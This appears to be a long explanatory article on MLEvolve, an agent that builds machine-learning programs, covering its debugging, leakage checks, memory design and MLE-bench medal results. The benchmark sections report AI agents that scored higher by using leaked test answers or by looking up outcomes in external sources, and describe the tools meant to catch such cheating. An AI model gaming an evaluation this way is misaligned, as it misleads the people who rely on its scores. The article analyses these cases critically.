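To see how they work together, suppose the coder had added the second image network to the retina program but left the final classifier's input at 2,048 numbers instead of the 4,096 the plan specified.

The Code Review agent reads the program before it runs. If the coder had forgotten to import the library that supplies the second network, this agent should catch the error. A mismatch in sizes is harder to spot by reading, because the relevant numbers may be far apart in the code, and in this example the review misses it.

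The framework runs the program, which stops with an error as soon as the first photographs reach the classifier. The Result Parse agent reads the output and reports a crash with no valid score. The search records a reward of −1, and the Debug agent takes over.

The framework now searches the memory with the error message. If another branch had a similar mismatch earlier, the record of its repair goes into the prompt along with the faulty program. The Debug agent is told to change as little as possible, so it corrects only the classifier's input size. The repaired program goes back through review and runs again. If it works, it gets a score and the search can build on it. If it crashes again, the Debug agent keeps trying until it succeeds or reaches a retry limit, which was 20 in AutoMLGen and is 10 in MARS.

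The leakage check exists because a program can run without errors and still print a misleading score. This is more dangerous than a crash, which is easier to handle because it is obvious.

### What the leakage check looks for

Leakage means that information from the validation data gets into training, which makes the validation score too high. This can happen when the same examples, or different photographs of the same patient, appear in both the training and validation data. A subtler leak occurs if a program adjusts the volume of all its bird recordings using an average over the whole dataset, because the validation recordings then influence the training data. In the combined draft for the bird task, the language model avoided this by computing the adjustment separately for each division of the data.

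A single leak could do serious damage in MLEvolve, because it could inflate a program's score enough to put it in the top three, and the search spends most of the last few hours on those three programs.

In AutoMLGen, the check for data leaks was one item in the general code review. MLEvolve assigns it to a separate agent, which can concentrate on how the program divides and processes its data. But that agent runs on the same backbone model as the agents that wrote the program, so it may miss the same mistakes they do. Du and colleagues don't report how many leaks it catches or misses. The agent examines only the program, so it can't detect whether the backbone model saw solutions to an old Kaggle competition during its own training.

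MARS relies more on fixing the split in advance. A script divides the data once, normally 80% for training and 20% for validation, and tests the result. Every later program uses that division. Another agent rejects a score if the program didn't compute it on the full validation set or if there are signs of leakage. In MLEvolve, the bird-call plan lists the data split among the things the coder must not change. That suggests each program contains its own split. If so, an accidental change could make two scores hard to compare even without leakage.

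### Records or lessons?

Du and colleagues present their memory as more efficient than the alternatives because it needs no additional language model calls to reflect on past attempts. In MARS, which does make such calls, one agent summarizes the results after a valid run. Another compares the new program with the best one so far and writes a lesson that includes the change that mattered, its effect and a general rule. A third agent discards the lesson if the memory already contains an equivalent one. MARS then adds the 30 most recent lessons to later prompts, without searching for the most relevant ones.

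In one case, MARS combined two image networks to detect cancer in tissue samples. The combination scored 0.976, while one of the networks alone had scored 0.982. MARS concluded in its lesson that the weaker network needed more training and was lowering the average, and it warned against combining models of very unequal quality. MLEvolve would store the plan, the lower score and any analysis the Result Parse agent had written. If the planner retrieved this record, it would have to work out the general rule itself.

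The difference in language model calls is smaller than it appears, because MLEvolve already uses the model to analyze each run's output, much like the first step in MARS. MLEvolve skips only the comparison and the check for duplicates.

The agent does seem to use its lessons. Chen and colleagues required it to cite each lesson it applied, and found citations in 65.8% of its programs. Of the lessons it used about improving programs, 63.0% came from a different branch, so this kind of memory also carries ideas across the search tree. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review all 3,611 lessons for accuracy. It judged that 88% correctly linked the change in score to a change in the code, and a manual check of 20 lessons gave 90%. By that review, about 420 lessons had the wrong explanation, and each could have misled the agent when it wrote later programs.

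*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, identifies the main danger of reflective memory as a wrong conclusion that shapes later decisions, which then seem to confirm it. The survey adds that the harm grows with the agent's lifetime, so a 12-hour run limits it. Plain records are less exposed, because a score is a fact even when the explanation for it is wrong. But if blending images failed only because of a poor setting, the record would still make the technique look bad.

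Studies of other agents disagree on whether reflection is worthwhile. *CoMem* (2026) points out that when the model that failed also writes the reflection, it tends to repeat one explanation from attempt to attempt. In *VRL-Bench* (2026), an agent that never saw its own reflections still improved from 36% to 50% by trying again. The early advantage of reflection didn't necessarily last as attempts accumulated, which matters for MLEvolve because it may make hundreds of them. However, *VirtualMLE* (2026) describes an agent that tunes recommendation models, a task much closer to MLEvolve's. Removing its reflection step made the results worse, and removing its memory made them worse still.

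Reflection can also make prompts expensive. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS cost about $60 per competition, while AIRA-dojo, another search agent, cost $39 despite making more calls. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the lessons and code included in MARS's prompts. MARS won medals in 43.1% of competitions, compared with 24.4% for AIRA-dojo, but the two systems differ in much more than memory. Du and colleagues give no comparable costs for MLEvolve, so it isn't clear how much their approach saves.

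The researchers tested MLEvolve on nine competitions, removing one part of its memory at a time. The full system won medals in six. Removing either the prepared list or the running record reduced that to four. The share of human competitors it beat fell from 82.4% to 76.1% without the list and to 73.6% without the record. Both parts seem to help, but a difference of two competitions could easily be partly due to chance. The test also compares MLEvolve's records only with having none. Finding out whether lessons would work better would require testing both kinds of memory in the same system with the same budget.

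## Does it learn on its own, without people?

MLEvolve learns during a run without human intervention, in the sense that it uses the results of earlier attempts to write better programs. Most of that learning ends with the run, because the next task starts with an empty running record and the same language model.

"Learning" can mean three things for a system like this. An agent can find a better program for the task it is working on. It can carry experience from one task to the next. Or further training can change its language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes.

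MLEvolve neither carries experience from one task to the next nor retrains its weights. If it finished the retina task and someone started it the next day on photographs of skin cancer, it would have to work out again whether a second image network is a good idea. An agent that carried experience forward could look up how the second network had worked out, and one with retrained weights might propose it without consulting any notes.

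### What improves during a run

Du and colleagues use "evolve" to describe how an agent accumulates experience from its trials, adjusts how it explores and refines its programs while working on a task. MLEvolve clearly accumulates experience and refines its programs. It also adjusts its exploration when branches stall, but the main shift toward refining depends on elapsed time. On the project's web page, they call the system "self-improving", but they link this to a memory that grows "during runtime".

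Du and colleagues checked whether the improvement lasts by tracking the share of human competitors that the best submission so far would have beaten. On a set of representative tasks, MLEvolve kept gaining until late in the 12 hours and finished at 98.2%. Plain Monte Carlo tree search leveled off much earlier, at about 70%.

The comparison matters more than the rising curve, because an agent that learned nothing would also improve if it kept its best result. Suppose every program's score were an independent random draw. The hundredth program would have a 1 in 100 chance of beating all the earlier ones. A run of 500 programs would produce a new best score nearly seven times on average, about five of them in the first 100 programs, so late gains would be rare. MLEvolve's continued progress therefore suggests that it builds on earlier work, as does its loss of medals when the researchers removed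 its running record.

All of this learning takes place in the prompts, because the model doesn't change. If the framework sent the model the first prompt again at hour eleven, its answers would be no better on average than at the start.

### What remains after the run

The public code starts each task with a separate command and writes the results to a new folder. The setup instructions include no step for loading the memory of an earlier run. Du and colleagues describe the running record as task-specific. They don't mention an order for the 75 competitions, though the order would affect the results if experience carried over from one competition to the next.

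Only the prepared list of models carries over from one task to the next, and people compiled it. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) compares 13 agents and classes MLEvolve's memory as "per-task", but gives it partial credit for using knowledge across tasks. The paper doesn't explain the partial credit, but the list may be the reason.

The backbone model's weights stay fixed too. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose weights Google doesn't release, so MLEvolve couldn't have retrained it. Du and colleagues also don't describe any step for training a model with downloadable weights.

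"Self-evolving" is therefore a fair description of the programs within a run, which change through repeated variation. Their scores help decide which ones are used to make new programs, without a person choosing. The term doesn't fit the framework well, because it keeps the same nine agents and settings for every competition. "Continuous learning" is more misleading, because in machine learning it usually means retaining what was learned from one task while learning the next.

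The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) compares such systems by what they update, what feedback they use, what later versions inherit and what stays under outside control. MLEvolve updates programs and records, and inheritance stops after at most 12 hours. Wen also cautions that repeated optimization alone isn't recursive self-improvement, which requires an AI system's gains to make it better at producing further gains.

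### What people do and what the system decides

People do a good deal of work before a run starts. For MLE-bench, engineers screened 586 competitions to choose the 75, and the benchmark supplies a new division into training and test data along with the grading code. Someone who wants to run MLEvolve then has to install the benchmark, download the data and enter an access key for the language model. After that, the work divides roughly as follows:

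| Part of the work | People | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Describe the task and choose the metric | Chooses an approach |
| Data | Supply the examples and hold back the test answers | Prepares the examples and writes the code that trains on them |
| Prior knowledge | Compile the list of suitable models | Decides whether and how to use an entry |
| Search | Write the rules, rewards and thresholds | Applies the rules and thinks of changes to try |
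| Errors | Limit the number of repair attempts | Finds the cause and rewrites the code |
| Budget | Allow 500 steps, 12 hours and one NVIDIA H200 processor | Spends the time on particular programs |
| Result | Grade the predictions | Picks the program that produces them |

The right-hand column covers most of what a Kaggle competitor does after reading the rules. In the retina run, nobody told MLEvolve to crop the photographs or suggested that the type of network might be why its scores had stopped rising. It also works reliably without supervision. Du and colleagues ran each of the 75 competitions three times, and all 225 runs produced a valid submission. AIDE, using an older language model, did so 82.8% of the time.

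The metric is probably the most important item in the middle column. MLEvolve can try hundreds of ideas because a program can measure each one within minutes or hours, but MLEvolve can't tell whether the metric is the right one. If all the retina photographs came from one type of camera, a program could score very well and still fail in a clinic that uses another type, and a person would have to anticipate that problem.

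People also designed MLEvolve's memory, and the system changes only its contents. *MemEvolve*, a paper at ICML 2026, points out that most agents rely on a fixed memory design chosen by humans. It introduces a framework that tries out alternative designs while solving tasks and gradually adopts the ones that work better.

### HASTE and lessons from earlier competitions

Kim and colleagues at the University of Alberta built an agent called HASTE to stop this kind of rediscovery. When HASTE finishes a competition, its language model writes two to five short lessons about what worked and what failed. A coordinating agent then assigns each lesson to that competition alone, to every task of the same kind, such as image tasks, or to all tasks. It rewrites the general lessons to leave out competition names and exact scores.

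One lesson from a contest on telling dogs from cats was that combining a strong model with a weaker one can make the result worse. Kim and colleagues report that this lesson later kept HASTE from making the same mistake in two other image competitions. By the end of the campaign, HASTE had 159 lessons, and 108 of them applied to a single competition.

On MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easier competitions, HASTE won medals in nine (40.9%) on its first pass. The total rose to 17 (77.3%) after it had accumulated more lessons. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 12 hours per competition. Its search was much simpler than MLEvolve's, changing one program step by step and undoing any change that lowered the score.

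The lessons were collected and tested on the same 22 competitions. Kim and colleagues tried to prevent an unfair advantage by withholding competition-specific lessons from the second attempts. But general lessons were still available, and some could have come from the first attempt at the same competition. For example, one lesson for image tasks came from a contest on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs. HASTE failed that contest on its first attempt and won gold on its second. If the lesson came from the first attempt, HASTE had it available for the second.

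HASTE repeated only the 13 competitions it had failed, winning medals in eight, and kept its nine earlier medals without another try, so the rise also isn't based on two complete passes. Because results vary from run to run, some of the failures would probably have become medals even without new lessons. If each retry had a 30% chance, about four would have won medals. Luck at that rate is unlikely to explain all eight, but nobody measured the actual rate.

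Even the "cold" first pass wasn't free of lessons. HASTE had between five and 59 available, depending on when it reached each competition. Kim and colleagues did run eight of the competitions with no lessons at all in a separate experiment, and the overlap is informative:

| Competition | First attempt | Second attempt | Separate run, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | No medal, 34 lessons | Gold, 55 lessons | Gold |
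| Bird calls | No medal, 32 lessons | Gold, 60 lessons | No medal |
| Toxic comments | No medal, 37 lessons | Bronze, 59 lessons | No medal |
| Random Acts of Pizza | Silver, 5 lessons | None made | No medal |

The retina task isn't good evidence that the lessons help, because HASTE also won gold there without them. The bird-call result is more encouraging. In the pizza competition, an earlier winner failed on another attempt, although the separate runs allowed only 11 refinements instead of 20.

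In that separate experiment, HASTE won medals in all eight competitions when it loaded only the relevant lessons. It won medals in five with no lessons, and in five with all 159 loaded at once. Irrelevant lessons seem to have crowded out useful ones, so an agent like MLEvolve wouldn't necessarily benefit from keeping every record from every task. However, the relevant lessons included those from earlier attempts at the same competition, so the experiment is better evidence for choosing lessons carefully than for reusing them on new tasks.

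HASTE also needed an average of 7.8 refinements to reach its best score when it started with accumulated lessons, compared with 16.3 without them. Fewer refinements didn't necessarily mean a shorter run, since its gold-medal run on the retina task made only one but took 11.5 hours.

In a cleaner test, the system would collect lessons from one set of competitions, then attempt a different set several times with those lessons and several times without them. Kim and colleagues list testing on separate competitions and repeating the runs as future work.

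ML-Master 2.0 also carries knowledge between tasks. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes how it turns raw experience into tested knowledge and then into more abstract "wisdom". Its design is based on computer memory, where a small, fast store holds what the processor needs now and larger stores hold the rest. The agent similarly keeps the details of recent runs separate from its long-term strategy. The paper's ICML 2026 version calls the system ML-ACE and specifies that the wisdom is meant to apply across tasks.

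MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of the full benchmark's competitions, while ML-Master 2.0 won them in 56.4% with twice as much time. The lower score doesn't show that ML-Master 2.0's memory across tasks is useless, because the system also used a different language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a different search method. To measure what the memory contributes, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without it.

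### ML-Agent and training the model itself

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained the language model instead, in *ML-Agent*. Two of its senior researchers, Bo Zhang and Lei Bai of Shanghai AI Laboratory, also worked on MLEvolve. Liu and colleagues argue that most agents for machine learning may consult past experience, but the models inside them never train on it. This criticism also applies to MLEvolve.

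The researchers started with a small model, a version of Qwen2.5 with about seven billion weights. They first trained it to imitate recorded runs by another agent, which had worked through deliberately varied lists of ideas. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards.

Practicing on whole runs would have taken too long, because a single one can last for hours. Liu and colleagues therefore collected situations from the recorded runs and had the model choose only the next action in each. An invalid action or a crash earned −1. An action that was valid but didn't edit the code, such as reading a file, earned 0, and so did running out of memory. A successful edit earned

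reward = (new score − old score) / (best human score − starting score)

If the starting program scored 0.70 and the best human 0.90, an edit that raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 would earn 0.25, and one that lowered it by the same amount would earn −0.25. Unlike MLEvolve's reward, which only steers the search, this one reflects the size of an improvement and changes the model that will write later programs.

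The researchers trained the model on nine tasks and tested it on three of those and ten others. It outperformed an agent running on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, and nearly matched agents running on GPT-5 while using much less computation. Because ten of the test tasks were new, these results are better evidence that learning carries over to other tasks than HASTE's results on repeated competitions.

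ML-Agent still depended on people to choose its practice tasks, design its reward and run its training before the tests began. A model trained this way could also serve as MLEvolve's underlying model, but Du and colleagues tested MLEvolve only with general-purpose models.

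## How did it score on Kaggle competitions?

Using Gemini 3.1 Pro as its language model, MLEvolve won medals in an average of 49 of the 75 competitions (65.3%) in MLE-bench, a benchmark that recreates Kaggle contests that ended years ago. MLEvolve did not compete in live contests, so a "medal" means that its submission would have ranked high enough on the old leaderboard to earn one.

### How OpenAI rebuilt the contests

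OpenAI's engineers started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They left out those organized by Kaggle users, which go through less quality control, then screened the rest by hand. At least two engineers checked each of the 75 they kept, according to the benchmark's paper, *MLE-bench*. Each competition had to have a complete description, use a metric that OpenAI could compute on its own machines, and ask for a table of predictions. The engineers also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle.

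They then sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimate was under two hours for 22 competitions (low complexity), two to ten hours for 38 (medium) and more than ten hours for 15 (high). The retina and bird-call tasks are in the low group, and the high group includes a contest on finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

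Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, OpenAI split the public training data again, usually setting aside 10% as a new test set. The retina contest originally had 3,662 graded photographs for training and 1,928 for testing. In the benchmark, an agent trains on about 3,300 of the graded photographs and is scored on the other 370 or so. The bird-call contest had only 322 labeled recordings, so OpenAI set aside a fifth of them, about 64.

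The engineers compared how each contest's example submission scored on the old and new test sets to check that the sets were similar. They expect agents' scores to be comparable with human scores, "especially on average". But in a single competition with 64 test recordings, a few lucky predictions could decide whether a submission wins a medal.

The grading code runs locally and uses the original contest's metric. During a run, an agent can check whether its file of predictions has the right format, but the checker doesn't return a score. In many contests, human competitors could submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard decided the final ranking. OpenAI compares agents with the private leaderboard because some people had tuned their submissions too closely to the public scores.

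### What it takes to win a medal

Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on how many teams took part, and MLE-bench uses the same rules:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus 1 per 500 teams |

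In a contest with 80 teams, the top 32 earn at least bronze, so a medal-winning submission may have beaten only 60% of the field. In a contest with 3,000 teams, the top 300 earn at least bronze and the top 16 earn gold. The sliding scale is meant to make medals reflect a similar achievement in both contests, and the medal rate counts a medal from either one equally.

A benchmark medal still differs from a Kaggle medal. In a live contest, a team competes with others that keep improving their entries until the deadline. The benchmark's leaderboards are fixed copies that OpenAI made in mid-2024, so any number of agents can win gold in the same competition. OpenAI also applies the medal thresholds to contests in which Kaggle awarded no medals.

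Agents also have newer tools than the original competitors had. The retina contest took place in 2019, and Meta released DINOv3, the image model in MLEvolve's first retina draft, in 2025. The bird-call contest took place in 2013, six years before the image network in MLEvolve's combined draft existed. OpenAI acknowledges that such progress may make older competitions easier. In OpenAI's first tests, agents won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones.

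The human competitors had advantages too, since they often had weeks or months to work and could see those public scores. OpenAI's researchers describe comparisons with humans as "not apples-to-apples" in their conference slides for *MLE-bench*.

### The main result

Du and colleagues ran MLEvolve on each competition three times with different random seeds, for up to 12 hours per run. The runs took up to 2,700 hours of processor time in total, which helps explain why researchers rarely do more than three runs per competition.

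The 65.3% is an average over single attempts. Counting the best of several attempts would have given a higher figure, because results vary between runs. When OpenAI gave AIDE with o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counted a success if any attempt earned a medal, its rate rose from 16.9% to 34.1%.

MLEvolve's average results across the 75 competitions break down as follows:

| Result | Competitions | Share |
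|---|---|---|
| Gold | 26 | 34.7% |
| Silver or bronze | 23 | 30.7% |
| Better than the median human, but no medal | 8 | 10.7% |
| Valid, but no better than the median human | 18 | 24.0% |

MLEvolve beat the median human competitor in 76.0% of competitions. In the rest, the program it produced after 12 hours of searching did no better than the median, even if the submission was valid.

MLEvolve won gold more often than silver and bronze combined. Chen and colleagues found a stronger pattern with MARS+, the higher-scoring variant of their agent, which won medals in 44.4% of the high-complexity competitions and gold in 37.8%. One possible reason is that a modern pretrained model, where one suits the task, can help a submission outscore nearly everyone who competed years earlier. Leaked test answers in a few competitions may also contribute.

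The overall result was stable. Du and colleagues report a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, which measures how much the average would typically vary if they repeated the whole experiment. With 75 competitions and three runs, only medal totals of 48, 49 and 50 fit those figures. The number of submissions above the human median varied more, from 54 to 60.

Five gold medals are enough to qualify for the rank of Grandmaster on Kaggle, and MLEvolve averaged 26 in the benchmark. OpenAI made the same comparison in 2024, when o1-preview averaged seven, but cautioned that the benchmark involved newer technology, altered data and some contests that awarded no real medals. The same caveats apply to MLEvolve. OpenAI also found that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, so a perfect score on the benchmark would match what took the most successful competitors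 years to achieve.

### Where the gain since February came from

The table compares these results with those of the February version from Du and colleagues, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The average number of medals per run is in brackets:

| Complexity | Competitions | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 80.3% (17.7) | 80.3% (17.7) |
| Medium | 38 | 57.9% (22.0) | 64.0% (24.3) |
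| High | 15 | 42.2% (6.3) | 46.7% (7.0) |
| All | 75 | 61.3% (46.0) | 65.3% (49.0) |

In the low group, both versions won 53 medals in 66 attempts, though not necessarily in the same competitions. More than three-quarters of the gain came from the medium group and the rest from the high group, where the system won two more medals over three full runs.

The improvement of three medals per run is small but probably not just luck. The February averages imply medal totals of either 44, 47 and 47 or 45, 45 and 48, so the strongest February run at best equaled the weakest June run. The newer language model may account for some or all of the gain.

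### How it compares with other systems

Du and colleagues compare MLEvolve with 11 other systems. The table below includes five of them, including the 2024 AIDE baseline and MLEvolve's closest rivals. The runner-up, AIBuildAI, is an agent that builds AI models. Its developers described it in April 2026. All results are percentages.

| System | Language model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All | Gold |
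|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 | 17.3 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 | 19.6 |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro preview | 24 | 78.8 | 60.5 | 44.4 | 62.7 | 33.8 |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 63.1 | 25.8 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 12 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 |

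Only the last row comes from the MLEvolve team's own experiments. The team copied the other figures from OpenAI's leaderboard or from the individual systems' papers. The results for AIDE, AIRA-dojo and ML-Master 2.0 match the leaderboard. MARS+ and AIBuildAI aren't listed there, so their results must come from their developers' papers. Chen and colleagues tested MARS+ in their own computing environment and listed the leaderboard results under a separate heading, but the MLEvolve table doesn't separate the two.

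Nobody ran the six systems under the same conditions, and no two used the same language model. MLEvolve ran for half as many hours as the others, but on a much more powerful processor than the one in OpenAI's standard setup, so it didn't necessarily use half as much computation. The full table leaves out Disarray, whose higher score is flagged for leakage on the leaderboard.

MLEvolve won slightly more medals than its closest rivals, with 49 per run compared with about 47 for both AIBuildAI and MARS+. MLEvolve and AIBuildAI each won seven medals out of 15 in the high group. MLEvolve had a larger lead over AIBuildAI in gold medals, with 26 to about 19, but was about level with MARS+, which averaged just over 25.

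MLEvolve's lead over AIDE is much larger, especially in the medium group, where MLEvolve won about 24 of a possible 38 medals and AIDE won about three. AIDE did slightly better in the high group than in the medium one, which is possible because the levels reflect how long a sensible solution takes to build, not how strong the human competition was.

The leading systems now score about the same on the low group. ML-Master 2.0, AIBuildAI, MARS+ and MLEvolve all averaged between 16.7 and 17.7 medals out of 22. MLE-bench Lite is just the low group, so HASTE's 77.3% on Lite, which included second attempts, should be compared with MLEvolve's 80.3% from single attempts, not with its 65.3% on the full benchmark.

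Valid submissions don't separate the leaders either, since AIBuildAI and MARS+ matched MLEvolve's rate of 100%.

### How the score rose over 12 hours

More time doesn't help every agent equally. In *MLE-bench*, OpenAI's researchers gave AIDE with GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, and the extra time raised its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%. Its medal count sometimes fell during a run because it replaced a good submission with one it wrongly judged to be better. MLEvolve could make the same mistake, since it also must choose among its programs without seeing the test answers.

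On the tasks that Du and colleagues selected for tracking progress over time, MLEvolve's final beat ratio, the average share of human competitors it outscored, was 98.2%, against about 70% for plain Monte Carlo tree search. In a contest with 3,000 teams, a score that beat 98.2% of them would place about 55th and earn a silver medal, while one that beat 70% would place about 900th, far below bronze. But in a contest with 80 teams, beating 70% would be enough for bronze.

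MLEvolve looks stronger on the selected tasks than elsewhere. Its beat ratio was 88.4% on the 22 low-complexity competitions and 82.4% on a set of nine that covered all three complexity levels. When Du and colleagues replaced MLEvolve's search with plain tree search on the 22 competitions, the beat ratio fell by 8.5 points, to 79.9%, compared with a gap of about 28 points on the selected tasks.

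## How far can the medal rate be trusted?

The 65.3% medal rate is probably an accurate record of how MLEvolve did on these 75 competitions. It is weaker evidence that MLEvolve is better than its closest rivals, or that it would do as well on contests whose solutions aren't already online.

### Half the time, on a much faster chip

Du and colleagues emphasize that MLEvolve ran for 12 hours per competition, "half the standard runtime", but it did not use half the standard computing power. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, 24 hours on a machine with one NVIDIA A10, a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. It asks developers to report any departure from this setup. MLEvolve used one NVIDIA H200, which has 141 GB.

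According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H200 also has eight times the A10's memory bandwidth and seven to eight times its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in neural network training. At peak speed, 12 hours on an H200 would equal 84 to 96 hours on an A10, about four times the recommended amount. The extra memory also matters because MLEvolve runs three programs at once, and a third of an H200's memory is 47 GB, nearly twice an A10's total.

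Real programs rarely reach a GPU's peak speed, and MLEvolve's machine was otherwise less powerful than the recommended one, with 21 virtual processor cores instead of 36 and 234 GB of RAM instead of 440 GB. That could slow tasks that spend most of their time loading images or fitting decision trees. A faster GPU also doesn't shorten the wait for the language model's answers.

OpenAI's early tests suggested that hardware made little difference. In *MLE-bench*, AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one A10 and 10.2% with two. But this agent was unlikely to gain much from extra hardware, since it never tried to use the second GPU in the logs that the researchers read.

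Newer agents do benefit from more computing power. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Meta on 30 of the 75 competitions. After 24 hours, the agent had won medals in 41.1% of runs with one H200 GPU and 57.8% with eight. Using more GPUs, like using a faster one, lets an agent try more programs in the same time, though the two aren't equivalent.

A longer time limit also helps. PiEvolve, an agent from Fractal AI Research, has two entries on OpenAI's leaderboard that use the same language models. Its medal rate was 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24. MLEvolve had a shorter limit, so it might have won several more medals with a full 24 hours on the same chip.

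The main rivals didn't all use the recommended machine either:

| System | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, in OpenAI's tests | One A10 | 24 | 24 |
| AIRA-dojo | One H200 | 24 | 24 |
| AIBuildAI | One, type not given | 24 | 24 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Two, type not given | 24 | 48 |
| MARS+ | Two, type not given | 24 | 48 |
| MLEvolve | One H200 | 12 | 12 |

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) gives the AIRA-dojo figures, and the GPU counts for the next three systems come from Hambardzumyan and colleagues. MLEvolve used half as much GPU time as AIRA-dojo on the same kind of chip. Its hardware advantage is clearest over AIDE, the oldest system in the table. The comparison with the three systems closest in score depends on chip types that are missing here.

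The surrounding software can affect the medal rate as much as the chip does. When Toledo and colleagues rebuilt AIDE in their own environment, its medal rate was 10.7 points higher than OpenAI had reported. They attribute the difference to more robust access to computing resources. A gap of two or three points between systems run in different laboratories could easily have a similar cause.

### Leaked answers and the claim of first place

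OpenAI's leaderboard has a column for known leakage. For entries since late April 2025, the maintainers tick it when a system's developers acknowledge that their agent used leaked test answers. Because the column depends on disclosure, a missing tick doesn't mean that anyone has checked the entry for leakage.

In April 2026, the two entries above MLEvolve's February version, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), both had ticks, while MLEvolve had none. MLEvolve was level with PiEvolve's 24-hour entry, whose true rate may be slightly higher because its figure counts missing runs as failures.

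The maintainers list four competitions in which the files supplied to the agent give away test answers. Disarray won medals in an average of 58.3 competitions. Even if it had won medals in all four of the affected competitions, excluding them would leave it with 54.3 medals in the other 71 competitions, or 76.5%. MLEvolve's June version would have at most 49, or 69.0%, and only if it had won nothing in those four. The known leaks therefore can't explain Disarray's lead, though Disarray might have found leaks that aren't on the list. Disarray also combined four language models from three companies, and its code isn't public.

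The leaks could, however, account for LoongFlow's entire lead over MLEvolve's February version, since it won only one more medal per run (47 to 46). MLEvolve's June version still beat LoongFlow, with 49.

Du and colleagues describe the June result as "the best among all existing methods", but Disarray's published score was higher. It would be more accurate to say that MLEvolve had the highest rate in its comparison with systems that hadn't acknowledged using leaked answers. Leaving Disarray out of the table is defensible, but readers then can't tell that a higher score exists.

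OpenAI has said it will fix the flaws together in a second version of the benchmark, because fixing them one at a time would invalidate the existing entries. It then plans to archive the current leaderboard. Version 2 was still a plan in April 2026. Two papers from September and October 2026 used the original competitions, including one of the four with leaked answers.

### The benchmark's known flaws

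The maintainers' list covers 11 of the 75 competitions, five of them in the low-complexity group. Not all of the flaws make a contest easier:

| Flaw | Competitions | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied files reveal test answers | Kidney tissue, pizza requests, smartphone positioning, gesture recognition | Allows very high scores without solving the task |
| Some speakers appear in both training and test data, and the test set has too many kinds of label | Spoken commands | Could raise or lower scores |
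| Some test molecules are missing from a data file | Molecular properties | Makes the task harder |
| Checksums don't match, or the sample submission lacks columns | Neutrino detection, catheter X-rays | May cause errors in preparation or formatting |
| The top and median human scores are almost equal | Two practice contests with tabular data, toxic comments | Tiny differences decide medals |

Excluding the four competitions with leaks can't change MLEvolve's medal rate much. Its rate on the other 71 would be 63.4% if it won medals in all four, and 69.0% if it won none.

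Two of the four competitions appear in MLEvolve's secondary tests. In the pizza contest, a program predicts whether a request for free pizza in an online forum will succeed. One data field contains the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. The maintainers say a program can use this field to make perfect predictions and that the competition should be dropped.

Du and colleagues ran this competition with four language models, and the scores ranged from 0.70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.79 with GPT-5.5. The score is the chance that the program ranks a random successful request above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A program that had exploited the leak should have scored close to 1.0. These runs almost certainly didn't use it, which is reassuring but doesn't rule it out for the main experiment.

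The kidney competition is harder to judge. It was one of the nine tasks used to test individual components, but Du and colleagues report only averages across them. MLEvolve's leakage check wouldn't necessarily help, because it looks for leaks between training and validation data, not for benchmark files that contain test answers.

Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia (2026), in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*, describe another way a system can get a perfect score on the pizza task. Their company's program looked up the outcomes in an external source, scored 1.0 and qualified for gold. They point out that the grading code checks a file of predictions, not how the system produced them.

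Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia report that their system reached medal level in 19 of the 22 low-complexity competitions (86.4%), compared with MLEvolve's 80.3%. They say their figure is a development result, not the success rate of an autonomous agent. The developers could see the grades between attempts, and four of the solutions used external sources or historical lookup, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

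OpenAI provides two tools for detecting cheating. One has GPT-4o search an agent's logs for signs that it broke the rules, such as writing predictions by hand. The other compares the agent's code with 50 leading public notebooks from the same contest and disqualifies any code that is more than 60% similar, pending review. OpenAI found no violations among its own agents in 2024. Du and colleagues don't report using either tool on MLEvolve.

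### Had the language model seen the contests before?

All 75 contests are public, and winners often publish their methods. A language model's training data may include those write-ups, or even the contests' data. This problem, called contamination, would make an agent perform better on old contests than on new ones.

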